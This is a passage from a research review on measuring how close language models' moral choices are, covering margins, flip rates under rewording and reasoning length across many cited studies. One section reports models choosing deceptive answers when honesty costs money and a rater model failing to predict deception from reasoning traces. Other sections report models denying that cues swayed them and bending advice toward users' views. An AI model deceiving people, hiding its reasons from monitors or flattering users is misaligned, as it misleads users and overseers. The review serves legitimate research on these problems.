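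The other versions added context. In one scenario, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that took them. Different versions added that his death could prevent further crimes, described the hostages' screams, or made the hostages the user's family. Such additions made most models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely, on average, to choose the action that breaks a moral rule.

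The average shift did not clearly depend on how often a model broke the rule without the added context. Sauter and Schirmer plotted each model's average probability with the added context against its average without it. A slope of 1 means that every model shifts by the same amount. The slopes were 1.07 for consequences, 0.87 for emotion and 0.89 for relationships, and all three confidence intervals included 1. With only 22 models, the intervals are wide, and the one for emotion extends down to 0.72, so a moderate dependence is still possible.

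The slopes can't rule out that close choices are easier to move than settled ones, because they compare averages across models. A model can average 0.3 whether its choices are close in every scenario or settled in every scenario. Equal shifts in probability can also require different shifts in log-odds. For a single dilemma, moving from 0.30 to 0.40 requires a log-odds change of 0.44, while moving from 0.05 to 0.15 requires 1.21.

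Ng and Kasneci's audit of social robots measures decisiveness more crudely, as the share of its 576 conditions in which all 100 answers were identical. That share was 52.4% overall, ranging from 32.6% for Mistral Large to 63.9% for GPT-4o. It also depended on what was at stake. For GPT-4o, it was 87.5% in conditions about larger and smaller groups but only 43.8% in those about younger and older people.

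These rates make the models look more lopsided than they were, because the audit sampled at a temperature of 0.7. At that setting, 100 identical answers imply a margin above 3.5, which for a direct answer corresponds to only 2.4 at a temperature of 1, or a choice probability of 0.92. The audit also always listed the larger group, the younger person or the person of higher status first. A preference for the first option can't explain the 64 of the 302 unanimous conditions in which the models chose the second, but it may have contributed to the other 238. Ng and Kasneci subtracted 5 or 10 percentage points from every share for the first option, and their main results held. This is a poor substitute for swapping the options, because position effects are large near a tie and tiny elsewhere.

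### Whether the choices fit a ranking

A small margin is easier to interpret if the model's other choices fit some ranking. Wasson and colleagues tested for this with one-sentence descriptions of wrongs, each violating one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for others' physical well-being. Five models compared wrongs for all 21 pairs of principles, at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices. A set fits a ranking if it contains no cycles, such as judging A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A.

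Thirty-six of the 60 sets fit a single ranking. If the direction of each choice were random, only 0.24% would fit, so the choices clearly have some structure, although Wasson and colleagues emphasize the sets that failed. Only eight sets passed a stricter test that required a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. Failing this test is not a defect for the study of conflict, because a single pair with a margin below 2.20 is enough to fail. DeepSeek V3.2 fit a ranking in 9 of its 12 sets but never passed the stricter test, and a model with a real ranking and some close choices would produce the same result.

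The effect of order is more damaging. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, reversing the pairs produced a different ranking or a different set of violations. In one of Grok's sets, a woman swerving her car to run over a squirrel ranked as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and the second least bad in the other.

Averaging all 12 sets for each model gave four of the five models a tidy ranking, but for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking matched none of the individual sets. Averaging over different dilemmas can therefore create a ranking that the model never followed. This result doesn't show that averaging the two orders of one dilemma is a mistake, because the study's averages combined severity levels as well as orders. To compare margins with stated difficulty, researchers should average over versions of a dilemma and keep the dilemmas separate.

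### Why margins can be extreme

Sauter and Schirmer suspect that post-training pushes probabilities toward 0 or 1. Three of their models started from the same pretrained Mistral 7B. Two of these, Zephyr and OpenHermes, made fewer near-even choices than the third, Mistral's own instruction-tuned version, so differences in post-training can change how decisive a model is. However, OpenHermes was trained on example answers, not rankings of alternatives, so pressure from human raters can't be the whole explanation.

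How much this matters depends on how post-training changes the log-odds. If it multiplies them all by five, margins of 0.2 and 2.2 become 1.0 and 11.0. The first choice is still closer, and token probabilities will show this even when samples don't. If post-training instead adds 3 to the log-odds of every action that follows a rule, a preference of +0.2 for following it becomes 3.2, and a preference of −2.2 becomes 0.8. The second dilemma then looks closer than the first, although it was less close before post-training. This is realistic, since Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models from most providers follow moral rules more often.

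Raw margins are also hard to compare between models. Huang modeled the log-odds as the difference between the acceptability ratings of the two courses of action, divided by a width s that describes how gradually choices change with the ratings. Estimates of s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95, although every model was sampled at a temperature of 1. A difference of 0.1 in the ratings therefore gives a margin of 3.3 in one model and 0.1 in another. Comparing dilemmas within one model, at one reasoning setting, avoids this problem.

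Reasoning complicates the measurement further, because the text usually names a choice by the time a model finishes reasoning, and this nearly determines the final answer. Suppose 60 out of 100 pieces of reasoning favor keeping the secret and 40 favor telling, and the final answer follows the reasoning with probability 0.99. The margin after any one piece of reasoning is 4.6, but across all of them the probability of keeping the secret is about 0.60, which gives a margin of 0.4. To estimate this overall margin, a researcher has to generate the reasoning many times and count the answers. The researcher could instead force an answer before any reasoning, but that answer can differ from the model's eventual choice.

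It is unclear whether reasoning makes the overall choice more even or less even. In an open model that Huang used as a check, reasoning halved s, which doubles the margin for a given difference in ratings. But in Ng and Kasneci's audit, asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the share of unanimous conditions from 59% to 27%. That prompt also named the country where the robot worked, but a separate condition named only the country, so the effects of the two changes can be compared. Sauter and Schirmer saw small differences with reasoning on, but they measured average probability, which can stay the same while individual choices become more extreme.

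Some companies don't reveal token probabilities, so Wasson and colleagues had to leave out Anthropic's Claude. They received probabilities for only the five most likely tokens from GPT-5.2. If the losing answer is not among them, its probability is at most that of the last token listed, so researchers can calculate only a minimum for the margin between the two answers. With Claude, researchers can only ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. This identifies close choices but can't rank the ones where Claude gives the same answer every time.

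## How easily the answer changes

A margin describes a choice under one prompt. Researchers can also measure a flip rate, which is how often the chosen option changes when they change something. The meaning of a flip depends on what they changed.

| Change | Example, for the user who promised to keep a secret | Should a settled answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase or reordering | "Stay quiet" replaces "keep the secret", or the options swap places | No |
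| Resampling | The same prompt again | No |
| Added considerations or social pressure | The third person will lose their savings, or the user says they would rather tell | Yes for the savings, debatable for the user's wish |
| Noise in the activations | Small random numbers added to the values the model computes internally | No |

### What may rightly change an answer

In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) give criteria for what they call moral robustness. A model's judgment should not depend on irrelevant facts, the order of the considerations, the number of turns in the conversation or the answer the user prefers. It should respond to new facts that bear on the choice. For example, someone who promised to meet a friend for coffee should normally keep the promise, but not if their own child has a medical emergency.

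Researchers simulated 48,000 conversations with four models, based on 200 dilemmas. In each conversation, the user gave one reason for an action and one against it, and a judge model scored the final advice from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do). Remarks about the weather made no difference, while relevant new facts shifted the score by up to 0.66 on everyday dilemmas. Swapping the order of the two reasons reversed the recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, and giving them in separate messages instead of a single message reversed it in 10% to 24%.

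Some of these reversals might have happened even if the same conversation had been rerun unchanged. Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation once at temperature zero, and commercial models are not fully deterministic even at that setting. But random variation between runs can't explain why the later reason consistently had more influence when the reasons came in separate messages.

The user's stated view moved the advice by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 in three of the models and had no significant effect on Claude Opus 4.6. Not every such shift seems to be a fault, since a user's own preference is a reasonable tie-breaker in a close decision about their own life. The models also produced more arguments designed to justify what the user already wanted, which is more worrying.

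A model can change its answer for a good reason, and it can also keep an answer it should change. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine models in simulated jobs. In one job, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended an upgrade to a confused elderly customer 96% of the time when the extra cost was trivial, but only 2% of the time when it was half the customer's pension. The higher cost was a good reason to change the answer. In another job, the same model insisted on disclosing details of a data policy after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors. That stability doesn't show that the original choice was easy.

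### From the margin to a flip

Editing the prompt shifts the log-odds of the model's choice, just as reordering the options does. Suppose an irrelevant edit lowers the log-odds of the preferred option by 0.5. If the model originally chose that option with probability 0.55, the log-odds fall from 0.20 to −0.30 and the probability falls to 0.43, so the model now prefers the other option. If the original probability was 0.90, the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.70 and the probability falls only to 0.85. The edit changes the preferred option only if that option's original log-odds were below 0.5, so frequent changes are a sign of a close choice.

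Comparing single sampled answers mostly hides this effect. If a model picks the first of two options with probability p, two answers to the same prompt differ with probability 2p(1 − p). If the edit changes p to q, an answer from before the edit and one from after differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

| | p = 0.55 | p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice probability after the push | 0.43 | 0.85 |
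| Preferred option changes | Yes | No |
| Sampled answers differ without the edit | 50% | 18% |
| Sampled answers differ with the edit | 51% | 22% |

The edit reverses the preferred option in the close choice, yet it raises the sampled flip rate there by only about one percentage point, compared with about four points in the settled choice. Flips from resampling are therefore only another estimate of the margin between the options. To learn more from a paraphrase, researchers need to compare the choice probabilities, or at least the most common answer, before and after the edit.

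### Fragility beyond the margin

Flip rates can add information to margins only because the same edit can have a larger effect on one dilemma than on another with the same margin. In the earlier example, the reasons total 0.45 for keeping the serious promise and 0.40 against, and 0.05 for keeping the trivial promise and 0 against. Both promises have a net lean of 0.05 and a choice probability of 55%.

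Suppose a rewording makes both promises sound more casual and cuts the weight of the reasons for keeping them by a fifth. In the serious case, the total in favor falls to 0.36, the lean becomes −0.04, and the probability drops to 46%, so the conflicted choice flips. In the trivial case, the total falls to 0.04 and the probability only to 54%, so the choice stays the same. This difference is informative because it depends on the total strength of the reasons, which the choice probability doesn't measure.

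The extra fragility could also arise because the model's answer depends on wording unrelated to the reasons. Researchers can check by comparing edits that change the emphasis on a reason with edits that change only punctuation or layout. If only the changes in emphasis produce extra flips, conflict is the more likely explanation. If punctuation and layout changes produce them too, the answer is probably just sensitive to wording.

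Rewording a prompt can change some models' choices far more than a margin measured under one prompt would suggest. Libert and colleagues wrote five paraphrases for each of five levels of stakes in three scenarios, and sampled each version 100 times. They subtracted the variance expected from sampling alone from the variance between paraphrases. The sampling variance is p(1 − p)/100, where p is the rate of choosing an action, so at p = 0.5 sampling alone gives a standard deviation of five percentage points. The largest shift from paraphrasing was 99 points, in Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate, and eight of the nine models had a shift above 50 points in at least one case.

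A 99-point shift is a change of more than 9 in log-odds. A researcher who had used only one of those wordings would have found a large margin and called the choice settled. But these are worst cases, and a single odd paraphrase can produce one. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five frontier models gave the same verdict on both paraphrases in at least nine of ten pairs.

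Added sentences can push hard too. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, used matched cues, such as a sentence stating that a thoughtful assistant would favor one group or the other. In one test about older and younger people, this sentence moved DeepSeek V3.2's choice rate from 47% to either 2% or 95%, depending on which group it named. Across three sets of questions, cues moved choice rates by an average of 12 to 18 percentage points, compared with 1 to 3 points for a simple rerun. Some cues backfired, and models often denied that a cue had affected them. Even text with no bearing on the choice, such as a description of a bad smell, can shift answers to MoralChoice scenarios, as Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*

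In two of the three sets, about 40% of the conditions with an even baseline moved more easily in one direction than in the other. The strength of the baseline preference explained at most 17% of the variation in this asymmetry. However, a baseline can be even when the model has a strong preference in most individual choices. In the task about whom to save, each rate averages over groups of one to ten people, so a model that always saves the larger group would score 50% even though nearly all its choices are settled. The results therefore don't prove that how easily an answer changes depends on much more than how strongly the model prefers it.

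### Verdicts on everyday disputes

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tested how editing 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum, where people ask whether they were in the wrong, affected the verdicts of GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Another model rewrote each post in 11 ways. The four models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. A verdict counted as flipped if it differed from the most common verdict across three runs of the original post. The paper also tested changes to the format of the question on a smaller sample.

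| Change | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Surface edits, such as an added sentence about the weather | 7.5% |
| Added self-criticism, self-defense or opinions of others | 10.8% |
| Retelling in a neutral first or third person | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Giving no instructions and no list of verdicts | 55.0% |

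Surface edits had a small effect on GPT-4.1, the most consistent model. Its answers differed across three runs of the same unaltered post in 3.9% of cases, but flipped in 7.3% after surface edits. This effect is not apparent in the average across models, because their answers to unaltered posts already differed between runs in 8.3% of cases.

The effect of retelling is harder to interpret because the retold posts also came with different verdict labels, such as "in the wrong" instead of the forum's acronyms. The study attributes the effect to narrative perspective, but the labels could have caused some of the flips.

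The study concludes that the format of the question matters most, but two problems weaken the evidence. The format tests used equal numbers of four verdicts, so they underrepresented verdicts that blamed the other party, which were the most stable and made up more than half of the full set. The 55% figure also depends on a classifier that sorted free-form advice into five verdicts and matched human raters only about half the time.

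Close choices flipped more often. The study measured the entropy of each model's verdicts over 14 runs and compared it with flips from a separate run. The correlations ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, although the abstract gives a range of 0.37 to 0.71. Even a correlation of 0.49 leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained.

Much of that remainder could be measurement error. If a model would split 80 to 20 between two verdicts at a temperature of 1, it would split 97 to 3 at the study's temperature of 0.4, and 14 runs would all agree about 65% of the time. Margins from token probabilities would probably predict flips better than agreement between runs. Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one flipped more than twice as often as those that blamed one side, which also suggests that flips concentrate in close cases. But verdicts that blame everyone or no one also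 lie between blaming one side and blaming the other, so a small change in either direction can flip them.

The explanations did not sound more hesitant when the verdicts became less stable. The study's hedging score is the number of confident words minus the number of uncertain ones, per 100 words, so a higher score means less hedging. Retelling a post in the third person flipped 27.3% of verdicts, more than any other rewriting, and raised the score by 0.082. According to the study, users may get less stable advice in a more authoritative tone. But the increase is only one more confident word, or one fewer hedge, in about 1,200 words, and each explanation was a single paragraph. It matters more that counting hedges would not have revealed the instability.

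Explicit deliberation made verdicts only slightly more stable. Four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, flipped on 19.4% of cases when the format changed, compared with 22% to 28% for the other models. Their reasoning text was a better guide than their hedges to whether a verdict would change. When they re-checked a conclusion or reconsidered an initial leaning under all three formats, their verdicts agreed across formats only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they never did so. The models tended to re-check on the same posts, so ambiguous posts probably cause both the re-checking and the flips.

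### Honest and deceptive answers

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest means losing something, and varied the size of the loss. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. When they had to answer immediately, open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families favored honesty about 80% of the time. They favored it less as the loss grew, and more when they reasoned first.

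Yuan and colleagues then paraphrased the dilemmas, resampled the answers and added noise to the activations. Deceptive answers flipped more often than honest ones under all three changes. The researchers conclude that deception is metastable, meaning a small disturbance is enough to return the model to honesty.

The margin explains at least part of this pattern. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of choosing honesty on each dilemma. When researchers resample, its honest answers flip 20% of the time and its deceptive ones 80% of the time, only because honesty is more common. To show that deceptive answers are especially fragile, researchers would need to compare honest and deceptive answers with equal margins.

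The noise results have a similar problem, because noise added during reasoning can change the words a model writes and so may partly be another form of resampling. Noise added at every reasoning step flipped deceptive answers more often, but noise added once before a forced answer mostly had no effect.

Another test provides better evidence, though not for every model. The researchers took pairs of reasoning texts that led to the same choice and gradually blended the two internal states the model had just before answering. In Olmo 3 7B, the choice stayed the same throughout the blending for every honest pair but for only half the deceptive pairs. In Gemma 3 12B, it stayed the same for 100% of honest pairs and 84% of deceptive pairs. In Qwen 3 4B, it stayed the same for all pairs unless the researchers also added noise.

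Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning reveals the choice. Using three different prompts, they had Gemini 3 Flash read reasoning by Gemma 3 27B that stopped just before the text gave away the decision. Gemini correctly predicted about 97% of honest endings but only 53% of deceptive ones, which they describe as no better than chance, although Gemma gave its final choice a probability above 0.9.

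The rater predicted deception for about half of the deceptive endings but only 3% of the honest ones, whereas guessing would have produced similar rates for both. With equal numbers of both endings, about 95% of its predictions of deception were correct. It seems to have assumed honesty unless the text clearly pointed to deception. A weaker replication with three models cut the reasoning off after 1,000 words. Its raters predicted 70% to 81% of deceptive endings, but many of those texts already revealed the decision.

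The researchers measured the probability above 0.9 at the end of the reasoning, which often already states the choice. Much of the earlier text read like a balanced list of pros and cons. A large final margin is therefore not evidence that the deliberation was one-sided.

### Arguments near and far from the first answer

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) varied how far an argument was from a model's initial position. Eight models rated 78 dilemmas from 1 (strongly prefer A) to 7 (strongly prefer B). Each model then saw a reminder of its answer and an argument for a rating on the other side of the scale, up to six points away. In six of the models, the average rating moved 31% to 50% of the way to the argued rating when the two were at most two points apart, but only 7% to 24% of the way when they were at least four points apart. DeepSeek-V3.2 moved a larger share of the way when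 the argued rating was farther off, and Qwen-2.5 moved about the same share at any distance.

Wang and Koch compare this to people, who tend to accept views close to their own and reject distant ones. GPT-5.4-mini closed 43% of the gap for near arguments and 24% for distant ones. But its rating moved at least as many points on the scale for distant arguments, about 1.2 for a gap of five compared with 0.9 for a gap of two. Near arguments for the other side are also possible only when a model's first answer is close to the middle, so distance partly reflects how mild that answer was.

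A model's confidence in its initial rating significantly predicted its movement toward the proposed rating only in DeepSeek-V3.2. Margins may still matter, because several models were almost certain of their initial ratings, which left little variation to test, and because a model can be confident in an evenly balanced rating, such as a 4.

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tested persuasion on stated beliefs rather than moral choices and found that models with lower initial confidence were easier to persuade. Asking for a confidence score along with each answer also made models easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. If the same happens with dilemmas, asking for a difficulty rating could itself make models change their choices, which is another reason to ask for the choice separately.

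The models' answers also depended on who a view was attributed to, although this has no bearing on the dilemma. Wang and Koch inserted into the prompt a rating that the model had not preferred and recorded how often the model then favored it over its original rating. GPT-4o did so 91% of the time when the prompt called the inserted rating the model's own previous answer, 44% when it was attributed to the user and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 13%, 11% and 8%. Repeating a question within one conversation can therefore make a choice look more stable than it is, particularly with older models, because the model's first answer is still in the prompt.

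## How long the model reasons

Reasoning length is the number of tokens a model generates as reasoning before its final answer, whereas margins and flip rates describe the answers themselves. It is the nearest equivalent to a person's response time. In the drift diffusion model of human choice, people take longer to choose between closely matched options because evidence builds slowly toward either one. If language models behave similarly, they should reason at greater length about a close dilemma than a lopsided one.

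### What the count includes

In open models, researchers can count the reasoning tokens directly. Companies with closed models often show only a summary of the reasoning, or nothing, but many report how many tokens it took. *Exstill* (2026) notes that OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output. The reported counts can be coarse. For example, OpenAI reports o3's count in blocks of 64.

The counts are not comparable between models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* gave five models 100 moral scenarios with reasoning off and then on.

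| Model | Average reasoning tokens per call | Verdicts that changed with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% |

The highest average number of reasoning tokens is 80 times the lowest on the same scenarios. However, the models ran under different settings. Claude had a cap of 1,024 tokens, GPT-5.5 ran at medium effort, and DeepSeek and Qwen had only an on/off switch. Models also divide text into tokens differently. The gap therefore doesn't show which model had more difficulty with the scenarios. It also doesn't show which model's reasoning had more effect, since Gemini used six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 but changed fewer verdicts.

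Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing each model only with itself, using ratios or logarithms. If a dilemma doubles Claude's reasoning from 33 to 66 tokens and Qwen's from 2,639 to 5,278, the natural log of each length rises by 0.69.

### What to hold constant

Even within one model, reasoning length depends on more than difficulty. A longer prompt gives the model more to restate, and people need more time to read it. To control for this, researchers predict log reasoning length from log prompt length, do the same for human response times, and correlate the residuals. In one experiment on choosing between explanations, item length alone correlated with response time at 0.67.

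A token budget can hide differences in reasoning length by cutting off the longest runs. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) gave OLMo-3 a budget of 512 tokens for moral choices, and the model finished its reasoning in only 8% of runs. When nearly every run stops at the limit, length can't vary with difficulty. A large budget creates a different problem, because some very long runs are malfunctions. On questions about preferences with a limit of 8,192 tokens, GPT-OSS used far fewer tokens on average than a Qwen3 model but reached the limit more often. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025) attributes this partly to loops in GPT-OSS's reasoning. Researchers should report how many runs reach the limit and read some of the longest ones.

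The effort setting should stay fixed too, although it sometimes has little effect. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, compared low, medium and high effort in two GPT-OSS models and found that reasoning length hardly changed on arithmetic. They concluded that the setting limits how much a model may write, while training determines how it divides its reasoning between easy and hard problems.

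Style is the hardest factor to control. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) found that, in models trained on moral argument, one training method shortened the reasoning and lengthened the answers, while another lengthened both. Two versions of the same model can therefore differ in reasoning length because one puts more of its argument in the answer. Asking for a one-letter answer keeps the argument in the reasoning, where it is included in the measured length.

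### Closely matched posts

The best evidence that models reason longer when a value judgment is close comes from content moderation. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) showed each of 1,854 people 15 pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs.

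Davidson set the difficulty in advance by randomly giving each post one of seven kinds of language, ranked from no slur to a racist slur. When the two posts are ranked far apart, the more offensive one is easy to pick. When both contain the same slur, the choice has to depend on weaker considerations, such as the topic, the replies and the number of likes. All the posts were similar in length, so longer prompts can't explain longer reasoning.

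People took 31% longer on pairs with the same slur than on other pairs. The models also wrote more reasoning, from 51% more for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 306% more for Qwen 3.5 9B. Near matches had a similar effect. When a post with a homophobic slur appeared beside one with a racist slur, Grok 4 used more than ten times as many tokens as when the racist post appeared beside one without a slur, and people took 26% longer.

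For single decisions, the correlation between a person's response time and a model's reasoning length was 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged both measures over each combination of slurs, the correlation rose to 0.85 to 0.93. It was still 0.72 to 0.88 without the combinations of two identical slurs.

The gap arises because single response times are very noisy. People read at different speeds and get distracted. Davidson estimates that the features that were varied across posts explain about 6.6% of the variation in single response times, after adjusting for differences between people and for practice. Even a perfect measure of those features' effects would therefore correlate with single response times at only √0.066, or 0.26.

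Averaging removes most of the noise. If a share s of the variation comes from the kind of pair and the rest is noise, averaging n decisions raises that share to

s / (s + (1 − s)/n)

There were 28 combinations of slurs, with an average of 967 decisions each. If the combination explains 5% of the variation in single decisions, it explains 98% of the variation in the averages. Averaging would then raise the highest possible correlation from 0.22 to 0.99.

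Averaging alone doesn't create a high correlation, though. When Davidson sorted the decisions into random groups, the correlations stayed at 0.14 to 0.19 on average, because every random group had roughly the same mix of easy and hard pairs.

Based on these results, reasoning length is a good measure of which kinds of choice are close, but a poor one for any particular choice. One long piece of reasoning about the friend's secret would be weak evidence that the choice is close, so researchers would have to average over many runs, or over many dilemmas with the same structure.

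Reasoning length also doesn't seem to distinguish conflict from indifference. When neither post contained a slur, people took 69% longer and the models wrote 109% to 1,009% more than when only one post contained a racist slur. The reasons for removing either post were weak, so these pairs resemble the trivial promise more than the solemn one. Like the margin, reasoning length appears to reflect how evenly the reasons are balanced, regardless of their strength.

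Some of the extra reasoning brought in further considerations. Davidson and two assistants coded 200 summaries of Gemini's reasoning. In cases with matching slurs, 95% of the summaries mentioned the topic of the posts, compared with 78% in other cases, and the summaries also mentioned replies and likes more often. This would be expected if Gemini were weighing a close case, although a summary can leave out what determined the choice.

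Davidson collected one answer per pair from each model, so the experiment can't show whether a model reasoned longest when its probability of choosing either post was closest to 0.5. Agreement with people is a hint that it did. Models chose the same post as the person 75% to 95% of the time on the fifth of pairs with the shortest reasoning, compared with 51% to 63% on the fifth with the longest. Two people might well disagree that often on such closely matched posts.

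### Repeated runs

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026), a study of everyday explanations, shows how much repetition can help. Arthur gave 120 people the beginning and end of short stories and asked which of two hypotheses better explained what happened in between. Each of the 160 items had a right answer. After correction for prompt length, people's average response times correlated with reasoning length at 0.23 to 0.55 in seven reasoning models.

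For GPT-OSS-20B, a single run at temperature 0 gave a correlation of 0.41, and the average of 25 runs at temperature 1 gave 0.55. The estimate settled after 19 runs. Because the temperature also changed, averaging may not account for the whole improvement. About 20 runs per dilemma is still a sensible starting point, and the same runs can be used to estimate the choice probability.

DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, reached 0.20 when prompted to think step by step. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, reached 0.33, but the difference was not statistically significant. Training for reasoning may therefore strengthen the link between length and difficulty without being necessary for it.

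### Opposing reasons and high stakes

A choice can involve opposing reasons without being close, and it can be important without involving opposing reasons or being close. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest to separating these three properties. In it, 21 models played a manager who assigns projects to a human worker or an AI system. The prompt gave the difference in expected accuracy between the worker and the AI, and how much the worker would enjoy the project. Accuracy and enjoyment conflict when, for example, the AI would be more accurate but the worker would enjoy the project.

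Token counts were available for ten models. All ten used more reasoning tokens when accuracy and enjoyment conflicted, whether the stakes were low or high. But nine of the ten used fewer tokens when the stakes were high than when they were low.

Collins and colleagues find it interesting that models may reason less about some decisions when more depends on them. This may be because high stakes made the choices more lopsided. Most models gave accuracy much more weight at high stakes. In five of the 21, enjoyment never overrode accuracy, and in 11, it would have taken more than 20 points of enjoyment to offset one point of accuracy. If models reason longer about closer choices, they should reason less about these. If a model calls such a choice "agonizing" but reasons about it only briefly, the word may still be apt in the army medic's sense.

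The token analysis was exploratory, and Collins and colleagues did not compare reasoning length with how close each choice was. They could do so, because they sampled 40 answers per project from each model. If length depends on closeness, then among projects where accuracy and enjoyment conflict, reasoning should be longest where the 40 answers split most evenly. If it is equally long where all 40 agree, length reflects the presence of opposing reasons more than the closeness of the choice.

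### Length as a learned habit

Even if all these correlations hold, length may not reflect deliberation. Models learn from examples in which harder problems come with longer solutions, so they may write more just because a prompt resembles a hard problem.

In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) showed that imitation can produce this pattern. They trained a small model from scratch on mazes, each paired with a step-by-step record of a search algorithm solving it. The number of steps the algorithm needs measures a maze's difficulty exactly. On new mazes of the type used in training, the model's reasoning was longer when the algorithm needed more steps, but this relationship disappeared on some other types. On empty grids, the easiest problems, the model sometimes wrote until it hit its 32,000-token limit, and it found a valid path in only 5 of 100 cases.

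Palod and colleagues conclude that the length of a model's reasoning reflects how similar a problem is to the training data, not how hard it is. Their conclusion is convincing for their model, but that model learned only by imitation. Many commercial reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct answers. Hu and Wang cite a study of smaller models trained to imitate the output of such a model. The smaller models still wrote long reasoning, but the average correlation between its length and human response times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. If the match with human response times came only from copying a style, imitation should have preserved more of it.

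Hu and Wang's own results also show more than a general tendency to write at length. They made arithmetic problems harder in four ways, such as adding a third number or requiring a carry. The models reasoned longer on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying slowed people's responses noticeably when the problem was written in digits but not when it was written in words, and the larger model's reasoning length showed a similar difference.

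None of this shows that the same holds for moral dilemmas, where training usually has no correct answer to reward. Davidson combined posts at random, so the models probably hadn't memorized how much to write about each pair. But, as Davidson acknowledges, they could have learned to write more about ambiguous comparisons in general. The length of the reasoning would still help flag hard cases, but it would be less useful for checking a model's statements about its own choices, because it might reflect how hard the dilemma looks rather than how evenly the model is split.

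Researchers could separate the effect of a dilemma's difficulty from the effect of its wording by writing dilemmas that look harder or easier than they are for the model. They could use anguished language to describe a choice that the model always makes the same way, and flat language to describe one where its answers split almost evenly. If the anguished prompt produces longer reasoning, the length is mostly a response to style.

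Very long reasoning can be a sign of failure, so it needs to be analyzed separately. When *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted DeepSeek-R1's solutions to math problems by length, accuracy was 93% in the third and fourth tenths but 44% in the longest tenth. The drop was much smaller in QwQ-32B. *The Virtues of Brevity* (2025) found that longer solutions contained more signs of uncertainty, but only up to a length that differed between models. A straight line fitted through all the runs could miss a real relationship among the shorter ones.

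### Answers that settle early

The other main objection is that much of the reasoning comes after the decision. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), for instance, found that extra tokens on logic puzzles went mainly to verification. If a model has already decided to tell the friend's secret and then writes 500 tokens explaining why, those tokens are not a sign of conflict.

To find when a model's answer stops changing, researchers interrupt its reasoning and force an answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this after every sentence. They cut the text at that point, added the marker that ends the reasoning, then added the opening words of an answer and recorded the model's choice. The answer is settled after the last change in the resulting sequence of choices.

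Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The rate of change varied widely by task. Not counting brief reversals, the answer changed on about 77% of numerical problems, 33% of multiple-choice questions and 1% of tasks that involved picking a software tool.

The published figures appear to understate how much reasoning follows the decision. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B's answer never changed in 59% of cases, so all the reasoning in those cases came after the answer had settled. The reported average share of reasoning after the last change is only 36%, so it must leave those cases out. Including them would raise the average to about 73%.

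Datta and colleagues count whichever option is most likely as the model's answer, even if its lead is tiny. If a model starts with a 51% preference for one answer and ends at 99%, they record no change, even though reasoning greatly strengthened its preference. This would be a serious flaw for close dilemmas. They also filter out brief reversals, which are informative in close dilemmas because a model near a tie should switch back and forth often.

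In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) instead used probabilities to find the sentence that produced the largest jump in the model's confidence, which they called the commitment boundary. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so commitment was usually sudden. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in a Gemma 4 model and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS-20B. This difference is another reason not to compare the total length of reasoning between models.

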